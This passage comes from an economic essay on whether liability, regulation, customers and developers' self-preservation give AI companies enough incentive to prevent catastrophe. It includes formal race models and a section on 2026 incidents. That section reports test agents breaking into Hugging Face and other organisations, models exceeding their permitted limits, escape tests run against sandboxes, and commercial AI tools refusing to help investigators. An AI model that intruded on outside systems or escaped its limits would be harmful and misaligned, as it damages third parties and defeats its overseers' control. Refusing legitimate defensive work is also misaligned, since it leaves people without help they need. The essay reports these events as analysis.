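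Developers understand their models much better than officials do, which favours liability over regulation. Friedman also warns that a rule may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. If a law covers only models above a certain size, for example, a new design may reach the same dangerous abilities at a smaller size. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both liability and regulation is often better, as do the legal scholars whom Moore cites. Rules can set a minimum level of care, and liability can reward care beyond it.

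Shavell also argues that firms obeying the rules pay nothing for the danger that remains, so they may still choose projects that do more harm than good. The government would have to forbid such projects or tax them according to their risk.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules set in advance are likely to substantially change how developers protect their models. They would start with mandatory harm reports, audits and tests, and they accept that regulators will make mistakes. They cite cybersecurity as a warning against waiting. Congress did not require operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks to the federal government until 2022, twenty years after California's data breach law.

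Recent AI laws have mostly followed this approach rather than widening developers' liability. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some developers liable for harm their models caused. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, instead requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, about 0.0001% of OpenAI's value in March 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

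The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. The EU's revised rules on defective products still cover software. In California, SB 53 limits only the penalties under that law, not damages in an ordinary lawsuit, so victims of a catastrophe could still sue the developer for everything it owned.

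## Whether customers, reputation and self-preservation make up the difference

Premise 4 is that no pressure outside the law makes up for a developer's small share of the loss from a catastrophe. Two such pressures might make a developer careful even if the law can't make it pay. Customers might refuse to buy AI they can't trust, and the people who run AI companies might fear for their own lives.

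### Why unsafe AI might not sell

Narayanan and Kapoor expect customers to provide much of the incentive to make AI reliable. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that market forces will be the main reason firms keep people in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". A company that buys an AI agent to run its warehouse, for example, soon learns what the agent's mistakes cost, and then pays someone to supervise the agent or buys a better one. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, just as factory workers moved from manual labour to supervising machines.

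Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and has the best safety record of the four companies they compare. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for neglecting safety, and Uber had to sell it. Critics often accuse Tesla of testing unfinished software on its customers, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave open how much this will hurt the company. They believe that safety helped cause commercial success.

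Four companies are too few to establish that. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, is one of the richest in the world, and its money could explain why Waymo was patient and why it survived. Regulators also affected the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor call their role small but helpful, yet say that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. A regulator that revokes a licence stops a company's sales, however little the company owes the people it injured. The threat of revocation can therefore raise a firm's private loss far above the damage from a single crash.

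Customers also buy products that turn out to be unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by the medical software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Hospitals can count the missed cases and stop using such a tool, so market pressure can correct such failures, but only after some patients have suffered.

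### Where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to fail

Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces have arguably failed in social media. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and if it was, its maker's reputation suffers immediately. But when a teenager who spends hours on a social network becomes depressed, it is hard to tell whether the network's recommendations were to blame, and researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation systems do. Competition made things worse, because TikTok's success pushed other networks to rely more on recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

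Another exception is a company so powerful that its failure might cause civilisation to collapse too. It is then little consolation that the company would eventually go out of business. Their example is a single AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys people's data on a huge scale. They see that concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident, and would address it by spreading power more widely and making society more resilient.

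Narayanan and Kapoor also consider a small company whose AI agent escapes and copies itself. They call such catastrophes speculative and would rely mainly on defences outside the AI company, such as better cybersecurity. So even they don't expect customers to prevent the disasters that matter most to premise 4.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept premise 2. They write that American clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboat companies and mines once competed by neglecting safety, because the companies could leave others to bear the harm. This competition ended when regulation made the companies pay for that harm. They differ from AI pessimists mainly in expecting most AI risks to arise in particular industries, where regulators can do the same.

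### Why these pressures may be weaker for AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield are less confident about these incentives in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which they wrote while all three worked at OpenAI. They agree that customers, courts and regulators make most firms take care, but give several reasons why these pressures may be weaker for AI.

As with software security, buyers can't judge how safe an AI system is, and many of the people it harms never bought it. For example, a court system may buy software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, but the defendants suffer if its predictions are biased. AI may also harm future generations, who can't penalise anyone for it.

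Customers also lose influence if progress comes in sudden leaps. A company with a system ten years ahead of everyone else's could profit by using it to undermine competitors or seize resources, with little need for customers' approval.

Like Bengio and colleagues, Askell and colleagues expect competition to discourage testing. If every company cuts its testing to move faster, they write, the companies may finish in the same order as before but with more dangerous systems. Drug companies also gain from being early, but they don't behave like this. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

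This argument depends on companies gaining from being first, and Askell and colleagues admit that they may not. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit, which they regard as a worst case rather than a realistic description. Employees and managers often care whom their products hurt, and Askell and colleagues worry that treating companies as purely selfish could help make them selfish.

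### Competing customers and their supplier

Tsoy works out how much companies would invest in safety when several of them use the same supplier's AI model. In one example, travel agencies use the model to run chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from the others. But this business only moves from one agency to another, so the agencies as a group gain less from safety than each expects to gain individually. Each therefore invests more in safety than would maximise their joint profit.

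The size of this effect depends on the number of agencies, m, and on how similar their services are, γ, which lies between 0 and 1. An agency's own profit is more sensitive to its costs than the industry's profit is, by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

With five agencies and γ = 0.8, this factor is about 3.7. If doubling safety training halves the number of errors, investment rises with the square root of the factor, so each agency invests about 1.9 times as much as would maximize the industry's profits.

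The supplier has the opposite problem. In Tsoy's main model, it pays nothing when a chatbot fails, and it gains from safety only because customers will pay more for a safer model. It has to bargain with them, so it keeps only part of that gain. Suppose the agencies pay by subscription, the supplier has half the bargaining power, and it must collect four times as much data to double the effect on safety. As long as the agencies also do some safety training themselves, the supplier collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate separately, so the supplier doesn't collect it.

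The model is good news for everyday safety, because competition can push customers to demand more of it. But it leaves out catastrophic risk, and the result may not carry over, because investment in the model depends on what errors cost the agencies. An accident that harms only outsiders, and brings no fine or bad publicity, costs them nothing. If all accidents were like that, neither the agencies nor the supplier would invest anything beyond the model's basic level of safety. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the agencies could spend more than is best for their industry but less than is best for the public.

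### Developers who would die too

Self-preservation doesn't depend on customers. Askell and colleagues point out that a disaster affecting much of the population is partly a private loss, because it also hits the company and its customers, although the company may still give it too little weight. In the extreme case, extinction, the developer's leaders would also die, and they would bear that loss even though no court would be left to award damages.

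People do accept some risk of death for a large enough reward, though. Suppose that success would be worth a fraction g as much to a developer's leader as staying alive. If the leader cares only about himself, he accepts a risk of death, p, when

(1 − p)·g > p

which means that p must be less than g/(1 + g). If success is worth a tenth as much to him as his life, he accepts any risk up to about 9%. To accept a 1% risk, he needs a prize worth only about a hundredth as much to him as his life. Some people accept a risk of roughly that size to climb Mount Everest.

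A climber mostly risks his own life. But if the leader accepts a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

Only a hundredth of one of those deaths is his own. Fear of death therefore gives him a reason to avoid very high risks, but he may still take risks that would be terrible for everyone else.

Concern for other people could protect the public much better. Suppose the same leader cares about each stranger a millionth as much as about himself. Eight billion strangers then matter to him 8,000 times as much as his own life. If success is again worth a tenth of his life, the highest risk he accepts falls from 9% to about 0.001%. But few people's concern grows in proportion to the number of victims. Adam Smith wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that a man would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger the next day,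 but would sleep soundly through the ruin of a hundred million people he had never seen. Smith also thought that no one was wicked enough to sacrifice those people to save the finger.

Self-preservation can even favour speed. Suppose an AI firm's leader has a 1% chance of dying of natural causes each year, and believes advanced AI will soon cure the diseases that would kill him. Waiting a year then carries a 1% risk of death for him. If he thinks an early release adds less than one percentage point to the risk of extinction, he may feel safer going ahead.

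An AI company's leader also responds only to the danger he believes in. People who think AI is very likely to kill them are less likely to run an AI company, so its leaders will tend to be more optimistic than equally well-informed people. Even so, in 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three companies went on developing more powerful systems.

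### If a rival would deploy anyway

Tan's model of two players racing to deploy AI explains how people who fear a disaster might still risk causing one. Let V be the value of a successful system, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and D the loss to each player if it is not. If the second player gets none of the prize, the expected results are

first to deploy: π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

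second: −(1 − π)·D

The difference between them is π·V − I. The disaster drops out, because it hits the second player just as hard as the first.

Suppose a successful system is worth $1 trillion, deployment costs $100 billion, and there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost each player $20 trillion.

| | First to deploy | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Expected prize | $900 billion | $0 |
| Cost of deployment | −$100 billion | $0 |
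| Expected loss from disaster | −$2,000 billion | −$2,000 billion |
| Total | −$1,200 billion | −$2,000 billion |

If neither player deployed, both would get zero. But a player who is sure the other is about to deploy does $800 billion better by going first. It would still go first if the disaster were ten times as large.

In this example, going first is better than coming second whenever a successful system is worth more than $111 billion, but deploying has a positive expected value for the player who deploys only when the system is worth more than about $2.3 trillion. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". A larger disaster raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so it widens the range in which players rationally deploy at an expected loss.

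Even a player with no rival would deploy too early, because it would count only its own $20 trillion loss. Someone who counted both players' losses would wait until the system was worth about $4.6 trillion, and even longer if the disaster also harmed people outside the race.

Fear of disaster can also speed up the race directly. Suppose a developer believes its own system has a 9% chance of causing the disaster and its rival's has a 10% chance. Going first then appears to reduce the expected loss from disaster by 1% of $20 trillion, or $200 billion. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and says the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI justify their own work this way. A developer that fears a worse disaster sees a larger premium. If every developer believes it is the most careful, some must be wrong, but each still sees a reason to go first.

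### When holding back reduces the risk

The disaster cancels out of the choice between deploying and waiting only if waiting leaves the risk unchanged. In Tan's nuclear example, a country that doesn't strike first may keep the peace, so avoiding war remains a strong reason to wait. AI developers would be in a similar position if one company's restraint made others less likely to deploy.

Suppose in the earlier example the rival will deploy only with probability q. The player that waits then expects to lose q × $2,000 billion, while the player that deploys still expects to lose $1,200 billion, so waiting is better whenever q is below 60%. The size of the disaster matters again, and a larger disaster now favours caution. If it would cost each player $40 trillion, waiting is better whenever q is below 80%.

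Waiting can help even if the rival is certain to deploy. A rival that no longer fears losing the race might spend another year on testing and reduce the risk from 10% to 5%. The player that waited would then expect to lose $1,000 billion, less than the $1,200 billion it would expect to lose by not waiting. Tan's model includes this benefit, because longer safety research raises the chance of safe AI, but the comparison between going first and coming second holds the deployment date fixed.

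Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. The same is true in the example above, because a player who is sure that the other will hold back prefers zero to a loss of $1,200 billion. Trust therefore matters a great deal, and Askell and colleagues include it, along with large shared losses if cooperation fails, among five things that make cooperation more likely.

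Trust is harder to maintain among many companies. If five rivals each have an independent 50% chance of holding back, all five will do so only about 3% of the time, so a sixth company that holds back on its own reduces the risk very little. With an agreement that all six could verify, each could hold back knowing that the others were doing the same. Self-preservation may therefore be a better reason to sign such an agreement than to hold back alone.

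### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Clubic's *Première cyberattaque menée par un agent autonome* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own tests until 21 July. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported that its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests.

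These incidents show a gap in the argument from market incentives. Customers can refuse to buy an unreliable product, but at least one of the models involved was not yet on sale, and Hugging Face did not need to be an OpenAI customer to be harmed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the danger to come from using AI rather than developing it, but here the harm came during testing.

Hugging Face also handled the immediate response to the attack, and other developers' safeguards against misuse made that work harder. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that commercial AI tools refused to help analyse the attack because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open Chinese model, which reviewed more than 17,000 actions.

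Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' full records and to give a community of researchers $100 million of computing power, so that they could build better defences. According to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. The sum was about 0.01% of OpenAI's value in March, and it would not simply have repaid Hugging Face for its costs.

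Delangue did not want to sue. The Russian-language article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) reports that he told CNN cooperation mattered more than conflict, and that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for a long fight with the largest AI developers. He also described the talks with OpenAI as good. OpenAI could easily have afforded to compensate Hugging Face, but even a solvent developer can avoid paying for harm if its victims are small or depend on good relations with it.

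A public interest law group did sue OpenAI over the break-in, on 29 September (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group asked the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI called the suit without merit (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A court order could change OpenAI's conduct even if Hugging Face never claimed damages.

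### Why the developers paused

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another incident. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October because it did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests.

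Customers' preferences are a good explanation for the shelved release. A business doesn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, even if the agent endangers no one else. OpenAI gave up short-term sales but avoided selling a product that could have damaged its customers and its reputation. This is how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a developer to behave.

Pressure from customers explains the training pauses less directly, since customers don't buy unfinished models. But an agent that escapes its limits can also damage the developer's own systems, and another break-in would have made OpenAI look unable to control its products. The pauses were therefore largely precautions that protected the developer as well as outsiders, which makes them weak evidence that a developer would pay for a precaution that protected only outsiders.

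Regulators may have mattered too. Clubic reported in July that Washington was considering letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI. A developer that pauses voluntarily can hope to avoid a stricter order later. The lawsuit of 29 September came too late to have caused either of OpenAI's pauses, but OpenAI may already have been worried about such a suit.

There is less sign of pressure from investors. In late September OpenAI was seeking money at a much higher valuation than in March. It was not certain to get that valuation, and its rapid growth could have hidden some damage from the incidents. But investors had evidently not penalized it heavily for the July break-in.

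Staff and managers may also have acted from conviction. We can't tell from the public record, because a company would say it had paused for safety whether it was sincere or worried about its reputation. Better evidence would be an expensive step that protected people outside the company and that customers, regulators and investors had not asked for.

Anthropic had once promised something close to that. It pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026, months before the break-in. Under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change shows that a company can drop a voluntary promise when competition makes it expensive to keep. It doesn't prove that Anthropic had come to care less about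 catastrophe, because even a company that cared only about reducing the total risk would see little point in pausing alone if its rivals would take the same risk anyway.

An older promise has never been put to that test in public. Askell and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2018 commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable AI first. OpenAI itself would have to judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, so it could keep competing indefinitely without breaking the promise.

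The pauses do count against Tan's prediction that smaller disasters will not slow the race, since the winner still takes everything. In August, an incident far smaller than a disaster slowed OpenAI at least briefly, possibly because OpenAI did not think a short delay would make it lose the race. Tan's prediction might still hold when a pause would be longer or would let a rival take the lead.

This kind of pressure may also weaken as it reduces incidents. A visible incident alarms customers and officials, so developers spend more on preventing the next one. If incidents become rare, the alarm fades and developers have less reason to spend on prevention. This cycle can keep visible incidents at a level the public tolerates, but it does nothing to prevent harm that comes without warning.

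### Since October

OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September and resumed it on 1 October, less than a month later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company first tightened its security and blocked internet access. It also had teams of AI agents try to escape from their test environments and fixed the weaknesses they found.

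OpenAI ran the tests to find weaknesses in its own defences, but some of this work also helped other people. During the tests it found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and reported it to the developers, who released a corrected version that benefited everyone who used Brotli.

OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The July break-in was therefore not an isolated event, and many of those affected may have had to rely on OpenAI to learn what had happened. The number covers many kinds of incident, so it isn't a count of organisations that suffered serious harm.

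OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had published a review of OpenAI's internal systems that found several new weaknesses. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs. Customers, investors and the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the repairs worked.
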